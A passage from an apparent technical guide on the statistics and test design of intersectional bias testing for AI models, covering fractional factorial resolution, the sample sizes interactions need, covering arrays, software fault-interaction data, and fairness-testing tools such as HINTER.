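| V | Four-way or larger interactions | Three-way or larger interactions | 5 factors in 16 runs |

The four tests above have resolution III, which makes them unsuitable for measuring intersectional bias. A resolution IV design separates main effects from two-factor interactions but can still confuse those interactions with each other. If the fourth factor is the type of job, the interaction between ethnicity and gender is indistinguishable from the interaction between job and wording. A model that scores warehouse applicants differently under the merit wording, regardless of their ethnicity or gender, could then look biased against women in group B.

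Which runs a fraction includes matters as well as how many. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Fractional factorial designs* analyses a 16-run design for five factors, A to E, in which the column for B×C is identical to the column for D×E. That design has resolution IV, but a different set of 16 runs would reach resolution V.

Missing answers can lower a design's resolution. Stat-Ease's *Randomized Factorial Designs*, a guide to experimental design software, warns that one missing result reduces the software's smallest resolution IV designs to resolution III. The software adds two spare runs by default. A language model that refuses to answer a prompt would create a missing result of this kind.

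### Five training choices in 16 runs

A recent experiment on training small language models shows what resolution V can and can't deliver. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five published improvements, each of which could be on or off:

- small "expert" sub-networks, of which the model uses a few at a time
- Muon, an alternative method for updating the weights
- a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with a different kind of memory
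- extra normalisation
- a gate on the output of attention

Testing all combinations would have required training 32 configurations. Sengupta ran the 16 that have an odd number of improvements switched on (five with one, ten with three, and one with all five). He trained each twice, with different random seeds, on about 300 million tokens per run. The outcome was the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors (lower is better).

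The experts had the largest contrast (−0.098), followed by Muon (−0.051), the hybrid (−0.037) and normalisation (−0.019). The gate's contrast was +0.002, too small to distinguish from noise. But when Sengupta added the gate to a model with no other improvements, in a single run, it lowered the loss by 0.019. Testing one change at a time would have made the gate look about as useful as normalisation.

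Six of the ten pairwise contrasts exceeded the ±0.0043 noise margin Sengupta calculated. The largest, between Muon and the hybrid, was +0.012. If it is a genuine pairwise interaction, Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 without the hybrid and by about 0.038 with it.

That "if" is necessary because the experiment ran only half the design. The contrast for Muon and the hybrid also contains the three-way interaction of the gate, normalisation and the experts, and each of the other nine pairs is mixed with a triple in the same way. The second seed confirmed that the contrasts were repeatable, but it could not separate the pairs from the triples. Sengupta notes that a contrast could even be small because two large effects with opposite signs cancel out. In a bias test with five factors, the same design would mix the interaction of ethnicity and gender with, for instance, that of age, job and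 wording. Whether a tester can ignore the triple depends on how common such interactions are in practice. It is safer to avoid the mixing where possible by running the other 16 prompts, which takes far less compute than training 16 more models.

The second seed also made it possible to estimate noise directly. With one run per configuration, the model has 16 coefficients and 16 observations, so no data are left for estimating noise. Sengupta first used a standard workaround that assumes most effects are inactive and treats their spread as noise. This gave a variation between runs of about 0.020, nearly six times the 0.0036 he later found from repeated runs, and so made several real effects look like chance.

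### Irregular designs for prompts and retrieval

Regular fractions assume that any factor can be switched on alongside any other. That isn't always practical in prompts, because too many instructions can confuse a model. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) propose designs that switch on the same number of factors in every run. They search for sets of runs in which each factor appears about equally often, and so does each pair of factors.

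Their case study had 15 optional prompt components, such as "Think through this step by step", with exactly three in each prompt. That allows 455 prompts, of which they ran 21. Each run measured the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on the same 200 school maths problems. Balance made the precision of the estimates more even. In the three designs they tuned with a pilot experiment, the largest standard error was 1.16 to 1.37 times the smallest, compared with 2.87 times for a random design and 7.63 times for a greedy one.

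It is less clear that this produced better prompts. Xie and colleagues took the three components that each design rated highest and tested them together on new problems. The largest gain was 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6, and the random design did as well as one of the tuned ones. Harmful components were much easier to find. Eight of the nine designs picked out a harmful trio that lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points, largely because nearly all the designs flagged the instructions to set up equations and to draw a table as harmful.

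These designs also measure only main effects. Each prompt contains three pairs of components, so 21 prompts cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs and leave at least 42 untested. If two components interact, the estimates of their separate effects will include some of the interaction or miss it. Twenty-one prompts would therefore be too few to test for intersectional bias, which requires measuring the effects of pairs.

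Factors with more than two levels usually call for irregular designs too. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) studies language models that look up documents before answering. The study planned a "D-optimal" fraction of 242 configurations, chosen by an algorithm to make the estimates jointly as precise as possible. Practical problems limited it to 167, still enough to estimate 22 main effects and 28 two-way interactions. Aliasing in such designs is often partial, meaning that two effects are correlated but not identical. In this design, no three-way interaction had a correlation above 0.30 with any two-way interaction. This is better than complete aliasing, but a large enough three-way interaction could still distort the estimate of a two-way interaction.

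### Why interactions need more data

Even without aliasing, interactions are harder to measure than main effects. Suppose a tester collects *n* answers in each cell of a two-by-two design, and the answers within a cell have standard deviation σ. Each cell's average then has variance σ²/*n*.

The main effect of gender is the average of the two cells for women minus the average of the two for men. Each cell has a weight of one half, so the variance is 4 × ¼ × σ²/*n* = σ²/*n*, and the standard error is σ/√*n*.

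The interaction usually matters as the difference between two gaps. In the neutral-wording scores, the gender gap is −20 in group B and −8 in group A, a difference of −12. Each cell now has its full weight, so the variance is 4σ²/*n* and the standard error is 2σ/√*n*, twice the main effect's. Halving a standard error takes four times as much data, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect with the same power takes four times the sample, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times.

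To see what this means in practice, let σ be 20 points and the main effect 4 points. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero:

| Effect to detect | Answers per cell | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gap of 4 points | 196 | 784 |
| Gender gap that differs by 4 points between groups | 784 | 3,136 |
| Gender gap that differs by 2 points between groups | 3,136 | 12,544 |

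Gelman (2018) popularized this rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* and calculated the effects of ignoring it. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When it does detect the interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

Some readers of Gelman's post objected, correctly, that all the contrasts in a factorial design have the same standard error. But the E×G contrast is half the difference between the two gaps, and its standard error is also half that of the difference. The ratio of effect to standard error is therefore the same for both, and so is the required sample size.

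The assumption about the interaction's size matters more. In a follow-up post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), Gelman calls the half-size interaction a reasonable default for effects that are fairly stable across groups. But if the effect is 40 in one group and zero in the other, the average effect is 20 and the difference is 40, so estimating the interaction takes no more data than estimating the main effect. The factor of sixteen is therefore too high for a stark intersectional bias, such as one that affects women in only one ethnic group, but about right for a gender penalty that is somewhat worse in one group than in another.

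Higher-order interactions need even more data. For a fixed total number of answers, each additional factor in the interaction doubles the standard error of the difference, so a three-way interaction takes 16 times as much data to detect as a main effect of the same size. Unlike researchers who study people, testers of AI models can put the same CV in every cell. Differences in quality between CVs then cancel out, which reduces σ for both main effects and interactions.

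### Drawing every factor at random

A *conjoint* experiment draws the level of every factor at random for each profile, instead of choosing a fraction of the combinations. Social scientists use it to study how people weigh several attributes. *Causal Interaction in High Dimension* (Egami and Imai, 2015) describes a survey on immigration with nine attributes and over a million possible profiles. Its 1,396 respondents each compared five pairs of immigrants, so together they saw fewer than 1% of the combinations.

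Such a small number of profiles is enough because the usual target is an average. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the *average marginal component effect* as the average change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes, taken over the distribution of the other attributes. The result depends on that distribution, which the tester chooses. In the eight CV scores, the gender effect is −14 under the neutral wording and −8 under the merit wording. The average is −11 if both wordings are equally likely, but −13.4 if 90% of prompts use the neutral wording.

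An attribute's average effect can be zero even when the attribute matters a great deal, as with the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that even a narrow confidence interval around zero does not rule this out.

One way to look for interactions is to calculate an attribute's effect within a subgroup of profiles. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) does this in conjoint experiments that use language models in place of human respondents. *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* (Egami and Imai, 2019) reanalyses an experiment with human respondents, in which 547 Ugandan villagers chose between hypothetical presidential candidates. The original study had found that voters tended to favour candidates of their own ethnicity only if those candidates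 had a good record.

Egami and Imai distinguish two interaction effects for such data. The conventional *average interaction effect* is the difference between two gaps, measured from a baseline profile. Changing the baseline can change which combinations seem to interact most, and factors such as ethnicity have no natural baseline. Egami and Imai's alternative, the *average marginal interaction effect*, takes the effect of changing both attributes and subtracts the average effect of each, so comparisons between combinations don't depend on the baseline.

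However, the average marginal interaction effect can be zero for a given comparison even when the factors interact. Under the neutral wording, going from a man in group A to a woman in group B lowers the score by 26 points, and the average effects are −14 and −12. The average marginal interaction effect is therefore −26 + 14 + 12 = 0, although the conventional interaction is −12. Both cells fall 3 points below their additive predictions, so the deviations cancel when the tester compares them. The interaction appears only when the tester compares one of these cells with another, such as women in group A, who score 3 points above their prediction.

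Random draws avoid the aliasing built into a fractional design, but only if every combination has some chance of appearing. If researchers want to avoid odd profiles, Egami and Imai recommend giving them a small probability instead of zero. Small samples can still be unbalanced by chance and miss many combinations. If a tester sent the hiring assistant 864 random queries, each pairing of ethnicity and job would appear about 43 times, but any one of the 8,640 full combinations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing.

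### Balance and coverage

Fractional factorial designs and covering arrays both derive from orthogonal arrays. A two-level fraction of resolution V is an orthogonal array of strength four, so every combination of levels of any four factors appears equally often in it. Software engineers borrowed orthogonal arrays from industrial experiments in the 1980s, according to *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* (Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues, 2012). In 1987 Keizo Tatsumi observed that software tests need to include each combination only once. Engineers then moved to covering arrays, which exist for any set of factors and can leave out impossible combinations.

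Dropping the requirement of equal counts saves many tests when factors have different numbers of levels. *Implementing arrays for fault detection in R software* (Grömping, 2024) gives an example with six factors that have 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 levels. The full factorial takes 3,360 tests and an orthogonal array of strength two takes 1,680, but a covering array takes 56. The orthogonal array is large because its number of tests must be divisible by the number of level combinations for every pair of factors. For the hiring assistant, the same rule requires a multiple of 720 tests, while coverage requires 25.

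With a covering array, the tester can no longer separate effects cleanly. Kacker and colleagues print an orthogonal array with eight rows, and its first six rows form a covering array if the last factor has only three levels. In the full array, each of the four combinations of the first two factors appears twice. In the six rows, 00 and 11 still appear twice, but 01 and 10 appear only once. The two factors therefore have a correlation of one third, so a simple comparison of averages for one of them picks up part of the other's effect.

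Very small arrays have too few tests for detailed estimates. Six tests can cover every pair of values across eight yes/no factors, but estimating the average, the eight main effects and the 28 pairwise interactions takes at least 37 tests, one for each number estimated. Regular fractions come in powers of two, so a resolution V design takes 64 tests, and each may need several answers because of noise. Those 64 tests also cover every combination of values for any four factors, so a tester who runs them can check each answer for failures before averaging.

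## How many factors interact in recorded failures and published experiments

Pairwise suites and small factorial fractions both reduce the number of tests by neglecting combinations of many factors. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if those combinations rarely matter. Testers usually cite evidence from records of software failures and from factorial experiments in science and engineering, neither of which was about AI models.

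### Counting the conditions behind software failures

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold at once for software to fail. Their new data were 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system that gathers and stores scientific data. A single condition was enough for about two-thirds of the failures, and none needed more than four.

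In an earlier review of 15 years of medical-device recalls, testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws. That figure is based on only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, because the rest lacked enough information to count the conditions that triggered the failure. Testing pairs would have revealed 106 of those 109. If the other 233 recalls all needed three or more conditions, the share would fall to 31%, which is unlikely but consistent with the records.

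The NIST guide by Kuhn and colleagues puts six systems side by side. The table gives the percentage of failures that need at most the stated number of conditions:

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
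| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

Unlike the other rows, the last row covers faults that researchers planted, in 41 versions of one module. The browser and server figures may overstate how many failures depended on many conditions, because researchers counted a condition as necessary when the bug report left this unclear.

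The system closest to AI was the planner on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, an expert system that planned spacecraft operations without human help. Pairwise tests found over 80% of the bugs that affected whether it produced a correct plan, but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces. The researchers did not investigate how many conditions had to combine to trigger the remaining bugs.

In a tutorial, SBA Research (2019) added failures from systems including the MySQL database and the NeoKylin operating system, and still found none that involved more than six factors. NIST's *Our Research Program* puts the total at "thousands of failure reports". Most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more, a pattern NIST calls the *interaction rule*. The share of failures that tests of pairs of factors reveal varies much more than the six-factor maximum,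 from 53% to 97% across the six systems.

One likely reason for the pattern is that most branches in code test only one or two variables. Kuhn and colleagues counted the variables in 7,685 "if" and "while" statements from avionics software. About 74% tested one variable and 94% tested at most two, although one statement tested 19. Kacker and Kuhn (2016), in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, built a model from assumptions about how many variables branches test and what share of combinations testing has already exercised. The model closely reproduces the recorded distribution of failures.

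### What failure records leave out

A failure is recorded only after somebody runs into it. If each of six conditions independently holds for one user in ten, all six hold together for one user in a million, while any given pair holds for one in a hundred. A program could therefore contain many six-way faults that nobody has reported.

Complex failures are also harder to document. In *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff compared simple, repeatable bugs with "Mandelbugs", which have at least one indirect cause and are generally much harder to reproduce. The Mandelbugs appeared to involve more interacting factors. If that holds for medical devices, complex failures may be overrepresented among the recalls with too little information.

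Testing distorts the record in the opposite direction because it removes simple faults first, and the faults that remain tend to need more conditions to trigger them. This could explain why only 17% of the failures in finished network-security products came from a single condition, compared with 68% in the NASA system during development. But the medical devices were finished products too, and their failures were among the simplest.

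Under-counting is probably worse for bias than for software failures. Users notice a crash, but a rejected applicant can't see that the same CV with a different age or ethnicity would have got an interview. Even a severe bias against a rare combination of identities also produces few complaints, because few people have that combination.

### The dispute over pairwise testing

Pairwise testing became popular on the basis that most failures need only one or two conditions. Bach and Schroeder (2006), in *Pairwise Testing: A Best Practice That Isn't*, argued that the enthusiasm had gone too far, partly because pairwise suites did not find significantly more faults than random tests. Schroeder, Bolaki and Gopu (2004), in *Comparing the fault detection effectiveness of n-way and random test suites*, got the same result for both pairwise and stronger arrays, using programs into which they had injected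 faults. Their random suites covered nearly as many combinations as the designed ones.

There is also a practical objection that testers can let a neat table replace thinking about the product. In DevelopSense's *Pairwise Testing* (2007), the software tester Michael Bolton recalls building a careful pairwise table for a project that was a year late. A manager said it would impress the auditors. When Bolton finally used the product, he found so many serious problems that the pairwise tests were a waste of time. A commenter on his post defended pairwise testing as a starting point, useful for exploring a suspected risk or for agreeing in advance where to stop testing.

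In response to the critics, NIST says that strength two is too low. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations, though even this gives "no guarantee of finding all defects". Kuhn and colleagues had earlier called the failure data "not conclusive". For the hiring assistant, strength four takes at least 240 tests and strength six at least 2,160, a quarter of the full 8,640.

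Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2008), in *Combinatorial and Random Testing Effectiveness for a Grid Computer Simulator*, compared the two approaches directly. They varied 14 settings of a network simulator and counted deadlocks, in which parts of the network wait for each other forever. They ran each suite at five traffic volumes and compared it with the average of eight random suites of the same size:

| Strength | Tests | Deadlocks, covering array | Deadlocks, random tests |
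|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 0 | 0.25–0.75 |
| 3 | 161 | 2–3 | 3 |
| 4 | 752 | 14 | 10–13 |

Random tests did better than the pairwise array, and the four-way array did better than both. The paper's explanation for the first result is that a compact pairwise array leaves out many larger combinations. The pairwise array in the study covered 43% of four-way combinations, while random suites of the same size covered 50%.

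Most of the stronger arrays' gains can also be explained by their having more tests. About 2% of configurations deadlocked, so 28 tests of any kind would find about 0.5 deadlocks on average, 161 would find three and 752 would find 14. The covering arrays of those sizes found 0, two or three, and 14. There was only one array at each strength, and a count near 12 can easily vary by three or four by chance, so the four-way array's advantage over random tests is uncertain.

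The experiment still helps show when random tests are good enough. Kuhn and colleagues also simulated suites for 10 to 25 factors. With yes/no factors, random suites as large as a covering array covered 93% to 99% of the combinations. With ten levels per factor, they covered only 82% to 90% of pairs. The high coverage with yes/no factors may explain the earlier ties, since 16 of the 18 variables in one of the two programs Schroeder tested were binary. Random suites needed three to four times as many tests on average to reach full coverage. The hiring assistant's factors have up to five levels, so a designed suite should have a moderate advantage in covering pairs.

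### Active effects in 113 published responses

Failure records show how many conditions it takes to cause a failure, but not how often factors interact when nothing fails. A tester needs to know that frequency before using a fractional factorial design. *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (Li, Sudarsanam and Frey, 2006) re-analysed 113 responses from 46 published full factorial experiments, some of which measured more than one outcome. Because these experiments tested every combination of factor levels, no interaction was aliased with another effect.

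An effect counted as active if it stood out from the noise. This was true of 41% of main effects, 11% of two-way interactions, 6.8% of three-way interactions and 2.8% of four-way interactions. These percentages come from the paper's summary table, but its text gives different ones, so the downward trend is more reliable than the exact values.

Statisticians have names for these regularities. *Effect sparsity* means that only a few of the possible effects matter, and *hierarchy* means that effects of fewer factors are more likely to matter than effects of more. But the number of possible interactions rises with their size, at least up to a point, and this can cancel out the falling rates. If the same rates applied to eight two-level factors, the result would be:

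| Effect | Possible | Share active | Expected number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 8 | 41% | 3.3 |
| Two-way interactions | 28 | 11% | 3.1 |
| Three-way interactions | 56 | 6.8% | 3.8 |
| Four-way interactions | 70 | 2.8% | 2.0 |

Any particular triple is unlikely to be active, but the experiment would probably contain more active triples than active pairs. The rates may well be lower with more factors, because researchers can run a full factorial on only a few factors and will choose the most promising ones.

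The same rates matter for resolution V designs, such as the 16-run experiment on training choices, where each two-factor interaction is mixed with one three-factor interaction. If the rates applied there and effects were independent, the three-factor interaction alone would account for about a third of the active contrasts. That is too large a share to ignore when testing whether ethnicity and gender interact.

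The third regularity is *heredity*, which means that factors with main effects are more likely to interact. Two-factor interactions were active in 33% of cases when both factors had active main effects and in 0.48% when neither did.

Analysts use heredity to shorten a search for interactions. Strong heredity assumes that two factors interact only if both have main effects. *Approaches when Complete Enumeration is Practically Impossible*, a textbook chapter on predictive modelling, applies this to house prices. It first fits a model with main effects only, which keeps 12 predictors, and then looks for interactions among the 66 pairs they form. Weak heredity requires only one factor in a pair to have a main effect, so it leaves more pairs to check.

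One reason to expect heredity is that an effect confined to one cell also shifts the averages for every factor involved, as the penalty for women in group B did in the CV scores. An interaction leaves no main effects only if its parts cancel out. That would be a coincidence in a chemical process, but it may not be in an AI model, because developers can measure the gaps by gender and by race and adjust the model until both are close to zero. That procedure does not remove the interaction, and a search based on heredity would then skip the gender and race pair, as it would for the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women.

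Experimenters in engineering also choose factors for different reasons than bias testers do. They vary temperatures or materials because they have physical reasons to expect an effect, while bias testers vary ethnicity or disability because it should legally or ethically make no difference. The 41% figure for main effects therefore has no obvious equivalent in a bias test, and the interaction rates, which depend on main effects, are just as hard to apply.

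### Whether learned models follow the same patterns

The interaction rule plausibly holds in ordinary software because programmers write branches that test one or two variables. A language model instead combines many small influences, and a decision can depend on all of them at once. The earlier example, in which two additive penalties led to rejection only together, extends to any number of attributes. If six attributes each add 0.2 to the penalty and the rejection threshold is 1.1, an applicant who starts at zero is rejected only with all six, but an applicant who starts at 1.0 is rejected with any one of them. The number of factors behind a failure therefore depends partly on which CV the tester uses.

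There are few direct measurements on learned models, and most concern words instead of identities. Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024), a team that includes two of the NIST researchers, set out to test whether the interaction rule extends to machine learning. They trained three kinds of classifier on three standard datasets, one of them about people's incomes. For each prediction, they ranked the features by contribution and looked for the smallest set that was enough to determine the result. In most cases, a subset of the features was enough. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many features interact, because a few strong main effects would produce the same finding. One of the three classifiers, logistic regression, simply adds up the features' effects in its basic form, so it has no interactions on its own scale.

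Interpretability researchers have come closer by deleting or masking some of the words in an input, recording how the model's output changes, and repeating this for many subsets. Each word is then a factor with two levels, present or masked. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes interactions with coefficients that are the same as the regression coefficients of a two-level factorial, apart from sign conventions. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 coefficients predicted a small sentiment model's output as well as a much longer list did. This is very sparse, since even 256 words form 32,640 pairs. A model with only main effects predicted the outputs less well, so interactions still mattered.

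Butler and colleagues also found something like heredity, in 20 inputs from each of two tasks. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one word at a time from its set of words and checked whether the coefficients of the smaller sets were also among the largest. On average, more than 80% were. This measure tends to run high because every main effect scores 100% as long as the overall average is among the largest coefficients. In the paper's worked example, the score is 87.5% even though only one of the two main effects in the only interaction is among the largest.

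Other studies that masked words also found that a few interactions dominate. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to closely reproduce a model's outputs. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) reports that interactions among many words had average strengths close to zero in three older language models. But an average can hide a strong interaction. Ten words form 210 sets of four, so if one set had a large effect and the others had none, the average would be 1/210 of that effect.

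Theory doesn't settle how many factors interact either. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists conditions under which a network's interactions must be sparse, but one of them is that the network does not rely on interactions among very many inputs. A tester can't use this result to find out whether such interactions exist, because it assumes the network doesn't rely on them.

These results suggest that most of a model's behaviour depends on a small number of interactions, but they don't show how large the interactions behind a rare bias can be. They also come from removing words from a single text. Changing an applicant's ethnicity, the job and the language of the prompt replaces many words at once, so one factor in a bias test may already contain several interactions between words. Tests that vary those factors directly are better evidence of how many factors interact to produce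 a bias.

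## Fairness tests built with software-testing methods

The first fairness tests built on covering arrays examined small classifiers trained on tables with a row for each person and a column for each attribute, such as age or occupation. *A Combinatorial Approach to Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models* (Patel, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2022) gives a full worked example. The team, which included Lei, Kacker and Kuhn, who wrote the NIST guide to combinatorial testing, expected the interaction rule to carry over because even if many factors influence a model, only a few may be responsible for any one unfair decision.

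### Pairwise tests for tabular classifiers

Their method has four steps:

1. Treat every column of the training data except the outcome as a factor. Categories become levels directly. A decision tree cuts each numerical column into at most eight ranges, chosen so that people in the same range mostly have the same outcome.
2. Search the training data for rules about which values go together, and use the top ten rules as constraints.
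3. Generate a pairwise suite with ACTS, then replace each range with a random number from inside it.
4. For each test, change one or more protected attributes, such as sex or race, and keep everything else the same. If the decision changes, count a fairness violation.

Patel and colleagues illustrate this with a model for university admissions that uses gender (three levels), race (four), state (ten) and final score (eight ranges). The suite has 80 tests. In one of them, the model admits a white man from California with a score of 92 but rejects a Black woman with the same state and score. This violation doesn't show whether gender, race or the combination is responsible. To find out, the tester would also need the decisions for a white woman and a Black man with that state and score.

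The fourth step varies the protected attributes in every test, so the suite can cover more than pairs. If the tester tries every combination of sex and race each time, each combination appears with every allowed pair of other attributes. The array supplies varied backgrounds for the comparison.

The constraints are less convincing because they also exclude people who are merely unusual. In the admissions example, one constraint limits applicants from California to scores of at least 70, so the suite would miss a bias that affects only Californians with lower scores.

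The experiment used three standard datasets. Adult Income is census data for predicting who earns over $50,000 a year, German Credit is for predicting credit risk, and COMPAS is for predicting reoffending. Patel and colleagues trained four types of classifier on each. The table shows how many tests revealed a violation:

| Dataset | Tests | Protected attributes | Logistic regression | Random forest | Support vector machine | Neural network |
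|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 676 | Sex, race | 58 (9%) | 25 (4%) | 23 (3%) | 11 (2%) |
| German Credit | 81 | Sex, age | 5 (6%) | 10 (12%) | 9 (11%) | 26 (32%) |
| COMPAS | 64 | Sex, race | 27 (42%) | 37 (58%) | 24 (38%) | 4 (6%) |

These percentages apply to the test suites, not to the people the models would judge, because a covering array gives rare profiles far more weight than they have in real life. Results also varied widely between models trained on the same data. No test in the Adult Income or German Credit suites revealed a violation in all four models, and only four tests in the COMPAS suite did. A developer who switches to a different type of model therefore has to run the tests again.

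Both protected attributes had changed in just over half of the 259 violations. These cases are not necessarily intersectional bias, because Patel and colleagues do not report whether changing one attribute would have been enough. They also ran no other kind of test for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that a pairwise suite can find violations, but not that it finds more than the same number of random tests would.

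Perez Morales, Kitamura and Takada (2022), in *Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Software through a Combinatorial Approach*, compared covering arrays with random sampling. They started from Aequitas, an earlier two-stage tool. The first stage samples random profiles until it finds some whose decision depends on a protected attribute, and the second varies the other attributes of those profiles to find more. Their method, Coverage-Guided Fairness Testing, replaces the random sampling with tests from covering arrays, and it found more discriminatory cases than Aequitas did. This is evidence in favour of coverage, but the second stage can turn one discriminatory profile into many similar ones, so a higher count need not mean more distinct biases.

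A tool may also find discrimination against people who could not exist. *Toward Individual Fairness Testing with Data Validity* reports preliminary results suggesting that many of the discriminatory cases found by leading tools are invalid inputs. Constraints are one response. In *Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models using Combinatorial Testing in Latent Space*, Dahal, Shree and colleagues (2025) instead use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and can turn such numbers back into a record. They build the covering array from the compressed numbers and test the classifier on the reconstructed records. These records tend to resemble the training data, but the coverage guarantee applies to pairs of compressed numbers rather than to pairs such as "woman" and "over 55".

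Researchers have since tested larger models. *Scalable Intersectional Bias Auditing in Vision-Language Models through Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, by Bin, Choi and colleagues, combines covering arrays with an image generator because photographs of people with many combinations of identities are scarce. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) uses other standard software-testing techniques to generate intersectional test cases for language models, then compares the tone of the responses.

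### Swapping two identity words at once

The most detailed results for language models come from HINTER, the tool that Souani and colleagues built to find hidden biases. It starts from existing texts and, instead of using a covering array, tries every pair of replacements its dictionary allows for two attributes at a time. The dictionary comes from a collection of annotated social media posts and has 116 words for race, 230 for gender and 98 for body.

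One of their examples is a text about a "black man", which a model has to classify as positive or negative. HINTER finds a word for race and a word for gender, and creates three new versions:

| Version | Wording | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | black man | positive |
| Race changed | white man | positive |
| Gender changed | black woman | positive |
| Both changed | white woman | negative |

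The label changes only in the last version, so this counts as a hidden bias.

Before running a new version of a text, HINTER checks that its grammar still matches the original's. It compares the number of sentences, the part of speech of each word and the grammatical relations between words, but allows some differences when a replacement adds a word, such as "disabled man" for "man". Replacing "his" with "him" fails the check because the two words have different grammatical roles. The check discarded 97.58% of about 132 million candidate texts.

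The grammar check removes a lot of garbled text, but it can't establish that a replacement makes sense, so "funny and manly" got through. Souani and colleagues also describe the errors from discarded texts as false positives, which assumes that the check is always right.

They tested 18 models on five datasets. Sixteen were versions of BERT, Legal-BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, all small by current standards, each trained on one of four legal datasets. The other two were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which they also tested on film reviews. Overall, 14.61% of the texts with two changes produced a different output from the one for the original text, and 16.62% of those errors were hidden.

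These averages cover tasks with very different results. For film reviews, which have two possible labels, GPT-3.5's output changed in 7% of cases, and 28% of those errors were hidden. For EU legislation, where a model chooses several of 100 topic labels, its output changed in 91% of cases, but only 0.5% of the errors were hidden. A low share of hidden errors can therefore be a sign of a very unstable model, because if almost any edit changes the answer, the single changes do so too.

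### What a hidden error shows

Souani and colleagues found that single changes altered the output in 9.33% of cases and double changes in 14.61%. The higher rate for double changes is not evidence of interaction, because two changes give a model more chances to change its answer. If each of two changes independently had a 9.33% chance of altering the output, at least one would do so 17.8% of the time, which is more than the observed 14.61%. This comparison is rough because the two observed rates come from different mixes of texts. GPT-3.5's output changed more often after single changes (21.71%) than after double ones (17.26%).

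The number of possible tests also grows when two words change. A text with five possible replacements for its race word and six for its gender word has 11 versions with one change and 30 with two. This affects one of the paper's main claims, that single-attribute testing misses five times as many errors as intersectional testing (57,160 against 11,705), because there were also nearly five times as many double-change errors in total. Single changes missed 17.0% of the double-change errors, and double changes missed a similar share of the single-change errors, 16.6%.

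Counting original texts instead of generated versions avoids this problem. Depending on the pair of attributes, 6% to 10% of the texts that produced any error did so only when two words changed, and another 5% to 14% only when one word changed. A tester who skipped two-word changes would miss some texts that produce errors, but far fewer than the raw counts suggest.

Random variation can also produce hidden errors. Suppose each version of a text has the same small chance, *e*, of getting an unusual label for reasons unrelated to identity. The original and the double-change version will then disagree about 2*e* of the time, because either one may have the unusual label. The result looks like a hidden bias when only the double-change version is unusual, which happens about *e* of the time. About half of the errors caused by noise would therefore look hidden. If a third of HINTER's errors were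 noise and none of the others were hidden, about 17% of all its errors would look hidden, almost exactly the share Souani and colleagues found.

Noise may not explain their result, but they report no control that would rule it out. They set Llama 2's temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to zero and tested GPT-3.5 within about a day to limit the effect of updates. Such precautions don't always make a model consistent. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) used a temperature of zero where possible, but two commercial models still gave varying answers for 2% to 5% of the original inputs.

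Running each text several times would measure this variation. It would not detect a model that always gives the same answer to the same text but easily changes its answer when any wording changes, and the calculation above applies to that model too. A tester could check for this by also replacing pairs of words unrelated to identity. If replacing words such as "table" and "Tuesday" produces as many hidden errors as replacing race and gender words, the errors are weak evidence of bias.

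Even a repeatable hidden error may involve no interaction, because two small effects can add up to cross a decision threshold. HINTER compares only final labels, so it can't distinguish such an error from an interaction. Duan and colleagues could, because several of their models also output probabilities. They tested models that take an image and a text together by making small edits to the image, rewording the text, and then doing both. They looked for cases where the model handled each change correctly on its own but failed when the changes were combined.

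For each of these failures, they took the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong answer the model eventually gave. They then added the effects of the two separate changes on this difference to predict its value for the combined input. If the prediction already favoured the wrong answer, the two separate effects were enough to explain the failure. This was true of 83.5% of the 84,768 failures they could classify, and the other 16.5% needed an interaction to explain them. The share may be different for identity words, but these results are a good reason not to treat every hidden error as an intersectional effect in the statistical sense, even though the decision is just as wrong for the person affected.

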